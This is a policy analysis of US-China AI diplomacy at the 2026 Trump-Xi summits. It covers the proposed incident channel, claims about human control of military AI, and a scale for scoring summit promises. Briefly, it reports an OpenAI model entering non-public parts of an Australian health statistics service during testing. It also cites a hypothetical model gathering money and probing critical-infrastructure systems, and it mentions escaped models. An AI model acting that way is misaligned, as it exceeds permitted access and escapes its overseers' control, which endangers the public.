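The promise probably changed little, since neither government was known to be planning to let a machine decide on a nuclear strike. It also leaves a large gap, as an article in War on the Rocks explains. AI can raise the risk of nuclear war even when a human makes the final decision, because it can work too fast for anyone to supervise and can pass on errors that nobody notices. Suppose an AI system tells a president that there is a 95% chance of incoming missiles and eight minutes left to respond. Leaving the decision to the president keeps the Lima promise,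 even though the president has no way to check the 95% figure.

The article proposes that governments set a maximum acceptable probability of an accidental launch and require their systems to stay within it. This would be much more demanding than the Lima sentence and hard to verify, because each government would have to estimate how often its most secret systems fail and then convince the other that the estimate is right.

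When Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025, they mostly discussed trade. The Chinese account of the meeting listed AI among several fields with good prospects for cooperation, but the two governments did not hold formal talks on AI for almost another year.

### The three summits of 2026

Trump and Xi have met three times in 2026, and AI came up each time.

| | Beijing, 14–15 May | Washington, 24–25 September | Shenzhen, 19 November |
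|---|---|---|---|
| What people expected | AI and chips near the top of the agenda | No grand bargain, but perhaps a warning system | Progress on testing models, human control and incident alerts |
| What the American side said | The two sides discussed guardrails and would work on a "protocol" | The two countries have a dialogue and will set up an incident channel | The leaders agreed that humans must take part in major military decisions |
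| What the Chinese side said | The leaders agreed on a dialogue between governments | Almost the same as the Americans | Xi called for coordination on safety risks and for human control of AI |
| What existed afterwards | A plan to talk, with no date | One completed round of talks and a plan for a channel | The same plan for a channel, and no public rules for military AI |

### Beijing: China announces a dialogue

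According to CSIS, most observers expected competition over AI and chips to be a priority at the Beijing summit. One reason was Mythos, a model that Anthropic had released to only a few organisations because it was so good at hacking.

Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society writes in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* that Chinese officials first suspected the talk about the model was American hype, or an excuse to restrict China's access. Then they began to worry that American companies would build powerful hacking tools, keep them from China, and leave Chinese telecom networks and logistics systems exposed. Lee thinks this worry gave Beijing a real reason to want rules on misuse and a way to communicate in a crisis.

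On the first day of the summit, US Treasury Secretary Bessent said the two governments would set up a protocol on best practices to stop criminals, terrorists and other private groups from exploiting the strongest models (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). Afterwards, Trump said little about AI beyond working together on shared safety standards. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said the two sides had not discussed chip export controls.

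China announced the dialogue on 19 May, four days after the summit. Xinhua reported that the foreign ministry spokesman who announced it, Guo Jiakun, was answering a question at a daily press briefing. He gave no date for the dialogue and didn't say who would take part. When CSIS published its analysis that week, the United States had not issued a similar statement.

The United States confirmed the dialogue in stages. Bessent said that talks on the protocol would probably start within four to eight weeks, according to *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a set of recommendations from the think tank IAPS. The talks began in September, about 18 weeks after the Beijing summit. The White House fact sheet of 25 September seems to have been the first formal American text to confirm the dialogue, more than four months after Guo's announcement.

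The two governments may have had different things in mind. Bessent described a narrow project against dangerous private groups, while Guo spoke of promoting AI's development and improving how the world governs it.

Neither government wants terrorists to have these models, which makes the narrow project sound easier, but a serious version would require a lot from China. DeepSeek and other Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make a model work, so anyone can download and run them. Once a company publishes the weights, no government can take the model back. By September the protocol had disappeared from the leaders' announcements, and neither government has explained why.

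### Washington: a dialogue and an incident channel

The US and Chinese governments held their first AI talks under Trump as part of their eighth round of economic and trade consultations, which also covered tariff cuts and the trade truce, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* reports that officials met in New York and discussed sharing information on AI risks and giving early warning of threats. The American side proposed an alert system for incidents serious enough to threaten national security, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026).

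Max Zahn notes in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that OpenAI had called for secure channels for governments and operators of critical infrastructure to share information about threats. Anthropic and OpenAI had both announced they were slowing some of their development.

The leaders sounded further apart than their officials. Earlier in September, Trump told reporters, "Whoever wins with AI wins." At the summit, Xi said that AI must always stay under human control. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) summed up the day as Xi urging safeguards while Trump resisted curbs. Readers going by these remarks alone would probably have expected no agreement on AI.

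The two governments published almost identical promises of a dialogue and an incident channel. The texts in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* differ slightly on timing. The Americans expected the next exchange "by" November and the Chinese "in" November, so a meeting in late October would have fit only the American wording.

Neither government promised to limit anything. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, repeated his objection to global governance, writing on X that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift" towards it. The American government was therefore willing to exchange information with China but not to share authority over AI.

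A few days later, Chinese officials called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*, 2026). Both governments had agreed to discuss benefits as well as risks, and Beijing may care more about the benefits. If it uses the dialogue mainly to ask for better access to American technology, the next round could repeat the argument from Geneva.

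### What the channel would have to settle

The incident channel is the more practical of the two September promises, but its usefulness depends on who would staff it, which incidents the governments would report, and what should happen after a warning. The governments had not made these details public as of 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The 1963 hotline had an annex on equipment, and the 1971 accidents agreement listed events that called for a warning. The AI channel may have private rules, but outsiders can't judge them.

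An incident is hard to define because a model can do something alarming without causing damage. EconoTimes reports that in June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during internal training and testing. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records.

Suppose the model had entered a Chinese government database instead. American officials might decide that an accident without damage was too minor to report, while Chinese officials who found the intrusion might take it for spying. Christopher LaRoche warns of this kind of mistake in a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article cited by EconoTimes. He argues that the two countries lack shared criteria for notifying each other and a common understanding of how to respond.

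The company would probably know about the accident first. It would have to tell the American government, and an official would then have to decide whether to tell Beijing. Doing so would mean admitting that an American system had broken into a Chinese one, and perhaps revealing how. If the decision were left to the official's judgment, as under the 1971 agreement, the official could easily choose not to report the accident.

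Bessent has described the channel as a way for each government to report serious incidents involving its own models. That covers the OpenAI example but not everything experts have worried about. A 2024 Lawfare article proposed an AI hotline and gave two examples of when the governments might need it. In the first, an American drone loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea, and Washington wants Beijing to know that whatever the drone does next is unintended. In the second, an advanced model trained by a company in a third country starts gathering money on the stock markets and trying to get into systems linked to critical infrastructure. China notices and wants to call Washington, perhaps with only minutes left to act.

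A rule about each side's own models would cover the drone but not the foreign company's system. The governments could still use the channel for that system, just as American and Soviet leaders could use their hotline for dangers they hadn't listed. But an official is more likely to call quickly if the rules already provide for such a call.

A channel for discussing AI incidents also works only if the other government answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Beijing has often withheld contact with the American military when angry. An AI channel run by civilians might avoid this problem, though an incident that looked like an attack would probably bring in the armed forces within hours.

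The IAPS recommendations favour a lightweight but formal system for the two governments to notify each other of incidents and share information about them. That seems sensible, because the governments could start with a few clearly defined events and add more later, as happened with the missile notifications of 1971.

### Who runs the talks

Neither government has publicly named an office to run the channel. Bessent has been the main American spokesman on it. China's commerce ministry described the September talks and said follow-up would continue through the trade mechanism. So in practice the economic negotiators have taken the lead.

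This arrangement has clear advantages. Trade officials from the two countries already know each other and meet often, and both presidents care about what they produce. A separate AI dialogue could easily end after one round, as the Geneva talks did, because nobody would be responsible for arranging a second. Treasury and commerce officials can also discuss companies' AI systems without first settling how far the two countries trust each other's militaries.

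But the arrangement ties a safety measure to trade, so if tariff talks collapse, the AI talks may stop too, even though the danger of an accident would be the same or greater. Economic officials will also need technical staff who can tell a failed test from an escaped model. In the American government, most such staff work elsewhere, such as at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

Separating the channel from the talks would reduce the problem. Bessent and his Chinese counterparts could continue the talks, while duty officers in each capital staffed the channel day and night, whatever happened with tariffs. The nuclear risk reduction centres kept working through several political crises because permanent offices ran them.

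### Shenzhen: two accounts of human control

Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the third summit would advance the new dialogue, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The American side also expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". EconoTimes pointed out that China's public summary of the plans did not mention these subjects.

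The strongest claim about the meeting came from Bessent, who told CNBC the next day that the leaders had agreed humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He added that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".

One half of that statement covers "any" military decision, while the other covers only "major" actions. Read literally, a rule for "any" decision would rule out weapons that have existed for decades. American warships carry the Phalanx gun, which can detect, track and shoot at an incoming missile without a sailor approving each shot, because a sailor would be too slow. A rule for "major" actions would allow such weapons, but somebody would have to define "major". An order to invade an island surely qualifies. It is less clear whether a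 single drone's attack on a patrol boat does, though it could start a war.

Bessent used the narrower version again later in the interview, when he spoke of a "major military operation", so it is probably closer to what he thinks the leaders agreed. It is broader than the Lima promise, which covered only nuclear weapons. But the Lima promise is clearer, because a decision to use a nuclear weapon is easier to identify than a major military operation.

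The Chinese government published its account on the evening of the meeting, and Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) has one sentence on AI. In it, Xi says, without mentioning the military, that the two countries should coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control.

Xinhua attributes the sentence on AI only to Xi, as something he said China and the United States should do. Elsewhere in the same account, it writes that "the two sides agreed" to draw up an action plan for stable relations. It reports remarks by Trump on relations in general and Taiwan, but none on AI. According to the Chinese account, then, the leaders did not announce any agreement on AI in Shenzhen, though the action plan might include one later.

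Bessent could still be right. Xi had accepted a narrower promise in Lima, and someone who wants AI "always" under human control would have little reason to object if Trump said that humans should make the big military decisions. Such an agreement could take a minute of conversation. But Beijing published the Lima sentence immediately, and it could have done the same in Shenzhen.

More than a week later, on 28 November, Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, attributed the understanding to the American government and noted that neither side had explained how it would work. The understanding is best treated as one minister's account of a conversation until the Chinese government mentions military AI in a published statement, or the two armed forces include the rule in their planned memorandum on crisis communication.

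Some coverage made the result sound bigger. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the leaders had agreed on minimum guardrails for managing AI safety. Neither Bessent's interview nor the Chinese account contains that phrase. It also reported Trump as saying that he and Xi had discussed superintelligence with strong interest but had not gone into a definition, so they are unlikely to have agreed on what to do about it.

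### The November round, and Miami

It is unclear whether the promised November round of the dialogue took place. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, the governments had not announced a separate date for it, and by 5 December no separate round had received much public attention. Officials may have counted their conversations in Shenzhen as that round, since Bessent had said that the summit would advance the dialogue. They may also have held it quietly, or not held it in November.

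Holding the November round a few weeks late would not matter much, as long as a working meeting took place. The Geneva talks failed because there was never a second round. If the governments count Shenzhen as the November round, it will matter whether technical staff took part, because leaders and ministers with other appointments won't have time to work out how to report an incident.

Trump and Xi are expected to meet for a fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Trade is a more pressing topic than AI because the trade truce expires in January. AsiaOne reports that the final decisions on the truce and on tariff cuts appear to be left for this meeting. Bessent said he was approaching it with "a very realistic point of view".

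Patrick had heard in July that Washington saw the G20 mainly as a backdrop for the two leaders, so their meeting could receive more attention than the G20's declaration. On AI, a date for the next round or a named office for the channel would be a modest but useful result. Another statement that humans should stay in control would add almost nothing.

### Acts that pull the other way

Both governments kept competing over AI while they talked. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips. The new measures also covered chips in data centres outside China, where Chinese companies can rent computing power without importing hardware.

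A few weeks earlier, the American government had ordered its civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their computers and stop buying them. People's Daily Online's *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026) contrasted the order with Microsoft's offering a DeepSeek model to its customers. After Shenzhen, Bessent said that American companies had to keep their technological lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using.

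China has also tried to depend less on the United States. After Trump allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, a powerful AI chip but not Nvidia's most advanced, Beijing held up purchases. Lee explains that Chinese AI companies want the chips, while security officials fear becoming dependent on them. Bessent still described orders as scarce in November.

None of this breaks any promise the leaders are known to have made. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline during an arms race, when they needed it most. Bessent similarly said that a rule on human involvement had "nothing to do with competition".

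Competition can still weaken the channel. A government that believes the other is trying to cripple its AI industry will be slower to believe a warning. It will also be slower to admit that one of its own models has escaped, because the other might use the admission to justify more restrictions. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) quotes analysts who thought that the new chip curbs and the unfinished tariff deal could strain the improved relationship. The 2015 promise on commercial hacking is a discouraging example, since China had less reason to keep it after the United States imposed tariffs.

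### An institution, a ceremony or a mistake

Some people see the working-level meetings as the beginnings of an institution. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, argued in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) that talks between officials and between the armed forces, along with ways of managing crises, could make good relations more durable than personal diplomacy can. In the DigiChina collection, the sociologist Junmin Wang also saw institution-building as an overlooked achievement of the Beijing summit, though she meant the new boards on trade and investment. She thought regular negotiations might prevent surprise moves against the truce even if they didn't create trust.

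Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend learning from the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the U.S. and Chinese militaries have discussed safety at sea since 1998. They argue that the two countries can sustain a dialogue if they meet regularly, keep its scope narrow, and both see some value in it.

The AI dialogue meets only part of that test so far. Both governments have reason to fear an AI accident or an attack by criminals using AI, so both should see some value in talking. But "risks and benefits" is a broad subject, and one round in September does not make the meetings regular.

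The maritime agreement also shows how a political dispute can interrupt such cooperation. China cancelled meetings under the agreement in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and they resumed only in April 2024. An institution can survive a 20-month break, but a warning line that closes when relations are worst would be unavailable when it was needed.

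*The Manila Times* described the Washington visit as "marked more by pomp than substance" in an article republished as *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). The guests at the state dinner included Altman, Huang, Musk and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, but the three sentences on AI required nothing of their companies.

Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, gave ABC News a better reason for low expectations. She said both governments want to avoid a catastrophe, but both value AI for global competition, which makes it very difficult to take aggressive action together. Her argument applies strongly to an agreement to slow down, but less to a warning line, which lets each side keep competing.

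Ceremony alone doesn't explain why officials prepared and matched their wording so carefully, since they don't usually do that for something they intend to forget the next day. But they may still fail to finish the work, as officials did with the thresholds that ministers promised in Seoul.

Some people worry instead that the United States could lose its lead in AI by talking. Trump's reluctance to accept new guardrails and Kratsios's warning about global governance both reflect this fear. In May, Bessent called it "of utmost importance" that the United States stay ahead, and said Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails because of the American lead. On that view, China wants to use negotiations to gain the time it needs to catch up.

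The fear is reasonable for some agreements. CSIS estimates that the American lead is months rather than years. If the lead is six months, a six-month pause by American companies would erase it if Chinese companies secretly continued. Exchanging test methods could also reveal what American models can do and which dangers American officials take most seriously. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting by sharing limited, non-sensitive technical information.

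A phone call about an escaped model barely reduces that lead, however, and nothing the two governments have announced requires American companies to slow down. Washington also tightened its chip controls during the talks, which is evidence that the dialogue has not made it softer on China. Trump did allow the H200 sales, but he signalled that decision in December 2025, months before the dialogue began.

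A proposal by Paul Triolo, also of the Asia Society, would be a harder choice for Washington. In the DigiChina collection, he argues that it should at least consider bringing China under a "protective umbrella" for the defensive use of models like Mythos. Chinese engineers could then find and repair weaknesses in their own power grids and telephone networks before criminals used them. But those weaknesses are also useful to American spies, and the same models could be used to find weaknesses to attack. If the United States agreed to this, it would give up a real advantage, and the agreement would have far more depth than anything the two leaders have announced so far.

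## Indicators of substance, and how to apply them

Few summit promises on AI will require as much of a government as Triolo's umbrella would. Most require little, and a reader has to pick out the ones that will lead to further action. The cases so far suggest a working list of things to look for, two before a summit, seven on the day and three afterwards.

### Before the leaders meet

Leaders mostly announce what their officials bring them, so the best early sign of substance is that officials from both sides are working on the same promise. Trump and Xi's two autumn meetings illustrate this. China Daily reported that the two countries' negotiators held talks on AI shortly before the Washington summit, and both governments then announced an incident channel. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release,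 according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But he said this in a speech in New York, and no such exchange has become public since.

Outside experts' guesses deserve less weight. In July Triolo told Reuters that the governments would probably try to agree on basic terms, such as what defines a frontier model, but neither government's September list contains any definitions.

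Another indicator is whether the leaders benefit from keeping the promise or only from announcing it. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to ‘Strategic Stability’ in Beijing*, argues that Trump wanted visible results before the November midterm elections. An announcement was enough for that, and the elections are now over. China's fear of American hacking tools is a better sign, because an announcement does nothing to protect Chinese telephone networks.

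Leaders' remarks are most useful for ruling out large promises. Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026) reported that early on 24 September, Trump said he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that the Department of Justice was America's guardrail. These remarks correctly indicated that the summit would not limit AI, but they didn't rule out the incident channel it produced, because such a channel doesn't limit anything.

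### On the day

The governments should issue one agreed text, or national accounts that match, because otherwise it is unclear what they have promised each other. This is the easiest item on the list to achieve. Trump, Xi and Putin issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen but reached no new agreement on tariffs, rare earths or advanced technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026).

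A named office matters because someone has to do the work after the summit. The Seoul ministers assigned nobody to draft danger thresholds, and no joint draft appeared. With a date, readers know when to check, and officials know when they will have to explain themselves.

A defined trigger or threshold makes clear when a promise applies. Without one, a government that has had an accident decides for itself whether it was serious enough to mention. Commitments stated in money or numbers also leave less room for argument than those stated in adjectives. For example, customs figures will show in 2028 whether China bought 10 million tons of American coal in 2027.

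A way to verify a promise is most valuable when the promise concerns something governments hide, such as a model that has broken into a foreign network. The last indicator is whether governments give something up, such as missiles, money, secrecy or freedom to act, because a government that doesn't mean its promise will still sign a text that requires no sacrifice.

### In the two years afterwards

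After a summit, the easiest sign to check is whether the first follow-up meeting takes place on time, with people who can settle the details. A domestic order, law or budget line is better evidence, because civil servants act on those rather than on communiqués. The hardest test is whether governments still keep the promise after they quarrel, or after a new leader who never made it takes office. For example, American compliance with the Rio promises was poor after Trump took over from Biden.

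Three checks are enough for most promises. The dates below are calculated from the White House fact sheet of 25 September and the planned last day of the Miami summit.

| Check | What to look for | Washington | Miami |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | Both governments have published the promise, and somebody is in charge of it | 25 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 |
| Six months | The first meeting has taken place, and there is an order, a budget or a detailed text | 25 March 2027 | 15 June 2027 |
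| Two years | The promise still works after a quarrel or a change of government | 25 September 2028 | 15 December 2028 |

These intervals fit the Cold War cases fairly well. A month after Reykjavik there was still no agreement, but the Americans proposed a draft treaty within five months, and the leaders signed the treaty fourteen months after the summit. The Geneva clause on risk reduction centres led to an agreement 22 months later. Six months also leaves time for the 120-day American deadline for publishing important non-binding texts to pass.

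The 30-day check on Washington would have revealed very little, since on 17 November EconoTimes still found no public details of how the incident channel would work.

Two years can be too short to tell whether leaders will keep a promise. The 2015 promise on commercial hacking would have passed a check after two years and probably failed one after three. Trump's term ends on 20 January 2029, a few weeks after the last Miami check, so another check that summer would be worthwhile.

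### A scale for scoring a promise

The scale below is original to this report, and nobody has tested it on a large number of summits. It gives every feature the same weight by choice, not because of any research finding. A promise scores 0 for a feature if there is no sign of it. The two indicators from before the summit are not scored, because a reader who has the text can judge the text itself.

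| Feature | 1 mark | 2 marks |
|---|---|---|
| Shared text | The accounts overlap but differ on something important | One agreed text, or accounts that match in substance |
| Named office | One government names an office, or both promise to | Each government names who is responsible |
| Date | For the next meeting only | For finishing the promised work |
| Trigger or threshold | Examples, or a list with no agreed response | A list or figure, and what must follow |
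| Money or numbers | For part of the promise | For all of it |
| A way to check | Outsiders can see some of the results | Each side can inspect or measure what the other does |
| Something given up | A small or uncertain cost | A cost the government would otherwise have avoided |
| First follow-up | Late, or without the officials who do the work | On time, with those officials |
| Order, law or budget | Partly in preparation before the summit | New, and needed to keep the promise |
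| Survival | Part of the promise survives | All of it survives |

A statement can score up to 14 marks on the day for the first seven features, and up to 6 more later for the other three. Until a check is due, its 2 marks don't count towards the possible total.

### Three cases scored

The marks for the Bletchley Declaration and the INF Treaty show how things stood at their two-year checks. The Washington column covers only the promises on AI, as of 5 December 2026.

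| Feature | Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Washington summit, September 2026 | INF Treaty, 1987 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared text | 2: all the countries present agreed to it | 2: the two lists use almost the same words | 2: both leaders signed one treaty |
| Named office | 0: a research network with nobody in charge | 0: no office for the channel | 2: the risk reduction centres and a joint commission |
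| Date | 1: another meeting in 2024 | 1: talks in November, but no date for the channel | 2: three years to destroy the missiles |
| Trigger or threshold | 0: no point at which anyone must act | 0: no definition of an incident | 2: ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, with a duty to destroy |
| Money or numbers | 0: none | 0: none on AI | 2: missiles counted site by site |
| A way to check | 0: none | 0: none | 2: inspectors in both countries |
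| Something given up | 0: nothing specific | 0: nothing specific | 2: 2,692 missiles in all |
| **On the day** | **3 of 14** | **3 of 14** | **14 of 14** |
| First follow-up | 2: Seoul, in May 2024 | 1: the leaders discussed AI in November, but no separate round is public | 2: inspections began on schedule |
| Order, law or budget | 1: several new institutes, but the first two were already on the way | Not due until March 2027 | 2: the Senate approved it, and Washington created an inspection agency |
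| Survival | 1: the meetings outlasted new governments in London and Washington, but the warning of catastrophe did not | Not due until September 2028 | 2: George H. W. Bush kept to it after Reagan |
| **Total** | **7 of 20 (35%)** | **4 of 16 (25%)** | **20 of 20 (100%)** |

Bletchley and Washington had the same score on the day of their summits. Bletchley's total is now higher only because it has had more time to gain points. In January 2024, ten weeks after the Bletchley summit, none of its later checks would have been due, and its score would still have been 3 out of 14.

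The American and Chinese governments can write a firmer promise when they want to. By the same rules, their tariff arrangement from the Washington visit would get about 9 of 14. The American account in The Korea Times matches the list in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) (2), and both include a Board of Trade (2) and a figure of $30 billion in each direction (2). The American version limits the arrangement to "nonsensitive goods" without listing them (1). Customs data will show some of the results (1), and each government gives up a little tariff revenue (1), but there is no date (0). A good score doesn't guarantee speed. Two months later, the governments had not reached a final agreement on the cuts, according to BigGo Finance.

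The INF Treaty's perfect score is limited evidence that the indicators work, because the list was partly based on the treaty. Officials had also worked on the treaty for years, and no ordinary summit statement could match it. The table includes it to show what a perfect score looks like. The treaty had that score after two years but still collapsed after 31.

A reader who cares most about verification could count "a way to check" double. The INF Treaty would then score 22 of 22, Bletchley 7 of 22 (32%) and Washington 4 of 18 (22%). Both AI texts would fall slightly further behind the INF Treaty, but the order would stay the same because both score 0 on that feature.

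Doubling the weight on verification can change how texts rank when they differ on checking. Suppose one text names an office in each capital but allows no checks, while another lets each side inspect the other's incident records but names no office. If both have matching wording and a date for the next meeting, each gets 5 marks under equal weights. With verification doubled, the text with inspections gets 7 and the other stays at 5.

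The case for giving checking double weight is that nobody else may ever learn of a hidden AI accident. But Hoffman's team found no clear benefit from oversight or transparency outside trade and finance. A warning hotline also needs less checking than an arms limit, because a government at least knows whether it has received a call. Equal weights therefore seem a reasonable place to start.

Two careful readers will still give different marks. A strict reader might give Washington only 1 for shared text, because the Americans wrote "SI" and the Chinese wrote "AI". A generous reader might give Bletchley 2 for a named office, because Britain put Bengio in charge of the scientific report, although that was not part of the declaration. Such differences could easily separate Bletchley and Washington or reverse their order, but neither would score close to the INF Treaty. The scale is therefore better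 at showing large differences than small ones.

### How a reader can still get it wrong

Governments often announce the same thing twice. Xinhua reported in May that Xi and Trump had agreed in Beijing to an AI dialogue, and officials held a round of talks before Xi arrived in Washington in September. Yet the introduction to ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026), a discussion among China specialists, credits the Washington meeting with launching the dialogue. Readers can avoid this mistake by finding the earliest announcement and crediting the later summit only with what it added. The Washington summit added the incident channel and set a month for the next exchange.

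A repeated announcement can also be a sign of progress when each one adds something new. Trump and Xi chartered the Board of Trade in May and put it into operation in September, according to The Korea Times, and BigGo Finance dates its first meeting to 13 November.

New names are easy to mistake for results. The White House presented "super intelligence" as a term Trump and Xi had agreed on, and The Korea Times put it in its opening sentence alongside the incident channel. A simple test is to put the old name back and see whether anyone has to act differently. In this case nobody does, and China's own list still uses "AI". Wording can still matter, according to Liu, who thinks Beijing wanted the May summit to change how the two countries describe their relationship, so the phrase "strategic stability" was itself a success for Xi. The phrase may matter for Taiwan or trade, but it doesn't make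 an AI accident less likely.

A meeting can also take place without achieving anything. Biden and Xi promised talks on AI, and their officials met for a day in Geneva, but nothing came of it. The scale is open to the objection that it counts meetings as outcomes, because Bletchley gets 2 of its 7 marks for being followed by another summit. Without that row, Bletchley would have 5 of 18 (28%) and Washington 3 of 14 (21%). The row is still useful, because a promise will probably not be kept if its first follow-up never happens. Analysts cited by CBS News thought that the working groups from the Washington summit could help to keep disputes from escalating. A reader can judge such a group by what it produces, such as a telephone number, a list of incidents or a draft.

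One leader's account of a conversation does not establish an agreement. Trump said he wanted to leave AI where it was and that China did too, but The Business Times reported that Xi urged AI safeguards at the White House later that day. The "minimum guardrails" in a headline after Shenzhen also came from Trump, in an NBC interview, according to BigGo Finance. Xinhua reported that Trump called for more cooperation on super intelligence at the meeting, but its account doesn't mention guardrails.

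The test is whether the other government has published the same promise. If it hasn't, the reader should check again after the next summit, because it may have done so by then. The Heritage Foundation (2026) compared what the two governments published about Iran after the Beijing summit in May. The White House reported agreement that no country could charge tolls in the Strait of Hormuz, while the Chinese account called for reopening the strait as soon as possible. By September, both governments' lists ruled out tolls on international waterways. Bessent's claim about military AI could also become shared, but for now it deserves no more than 1 mark for a shared text.

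Readers who distrust summits may dismiss a modest clause that later becomes an institution. Hardly anyone noticed the clause on risk reduction centres in November 1985, but the centres are among that summit's most lasting results. The News International's *Was AI the real breakthrough at Xi-Trump summit?* (2026) reported that analysts thought the AI channel could matter more in the long run than the extension of the tariff truce. They may be right, but many small clauses lead nowhere, and a reader can't tell on the day which ones will last. Readers can, with little effort, list every clause that gives somebody a task and check each one after six months. If the people concerned have met and produced a draft, the clause deserves more attention than the rest of the text.

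The last mistake is to give a summit credit for a change that had already begun. The Chinese intrusions FireEye detected started falling more than a year before Xi promised to stop commercial hacking, and Britain had set up its AI taskforce months before Bletchley. It helps to check when the change started and whether it also happened where nobody had made the promise. The companies' safety frameworks are easier to credit to a summit than most results, because several appeared just before their deadline.

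### How other analysts judge summits

Liu puts more weight on permanent arrangements than this scale does. China can delay or quietly revise its purchases of aircraft or soybeans, but a standing board gives the two governments a place to bargain again. On that view, the scale should rate a standing body above a numerical target, and it overrates promises such as the one on coal.

Liu also lists questions that the new Board of Investment would have to answer, including which Chinese investments are welcome and what counts as control of a company or access to sensitive technology. The incident channel needs similar definitions. If an American company runs a Chinese open model and the model breaks into a bank in Singapore, the governments need to know whose model it is and who should report the incident.

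The scale gives full marks for a trigger only if there are both rules on when to give notice and an understanding of how to respond. Christopher LaRoche found that the United States and China lacked both. With only a list of incidents, Washington could call promptly and Beijing could take the call as the first sign of an attack.

Kyle Chan's suggestion to begin with technical information that isn't sensitive would score badly for "something given up". That is a reason to expect little change soon, but not to oppose the suggestion. Two governments that distrust each other may accept only a first step in which they give up little, and their officials can still learn from it how to work together.

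Some analysts time their checks to the leaders' meetings. In the DigiChina forum, Lizzi Lee wrote that China would need to make progress on the Beijing promises before Xi's visit in September, and the Heritage Foundation also identified developments to watch before that visit. Officials do work to these deadlines, but with four meetings planned in 2026, governments could always say that the next one would bring results. That is harder to do when the reader has decided in advance which dates to check for progress.

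A summit's topics are a weaker guide to substance. The Atlantic Council's *What to expect at the Trump-Xi summit in Washington* (2026) predicted that success would depend on a few issues, including AI safety, Taiwan and trade. That helps a reader decide which parts of the text to read first, but not whether a paragraph on AI safety has substance.

The scale gives no marks for legal obligation, one of the three qualities that Abbott and colleagues proposed for comparing agreements, because a binding agreement can have little substance. The Council of Europe's AI convention, for example, is binding but requires little of the European Union. A reader who disagrees can add a row for legal force, which would add 2 marks to the INF Treaty's score and none to either AI text's.

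Toronto's compliance scores work well alongside this scale. If a promise scores 90% for compliance but only 3 of 14 here, governments probably kept it because it required very little.

### What Miami would have to produce

Trump and Xi's planned meeting in Miami would need at least 4 marks on the day to score higher than Washington. Only promises that both governments publish should count, whether they appear in the G20 declaration or in separate accounts of the leaders' meeting.

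If the governments issued matching statements that humans must control major military uses of AI, they would make news and settle the doubt about what the leaders agreed in Shenzhen. But if they did so without setting out who must do what, or by when, the statements would get only 2 marks. If the governments also announced a month for their next AI talks, Miami would get 3 marks, the same as Washington.

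Naming the offices in Washington and Beijing that will run the incident channel would bring the total to 5. The governments could reach 7 by also listing a few incidents that require a warning and agreeing on what the side receiving the warning should do. The list might begin with a model entering the other country's power grid, hospitals or military networks without permission. The statement would earn another mark if the two offices tested the channel every month and published the results, because outsiders could then see whether it was at least working.

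None of these steps would require an American or Chinese company to slow down, so Trump's objection to guardrails need not prevent them. They would require each government to admit some of its own accidents, which may be harder than agreeing on the equipment. The smallest step that would improve on Washington is to repeat the September promise in matching words and add a deadline for opening the channel, which would earn 4 marks.
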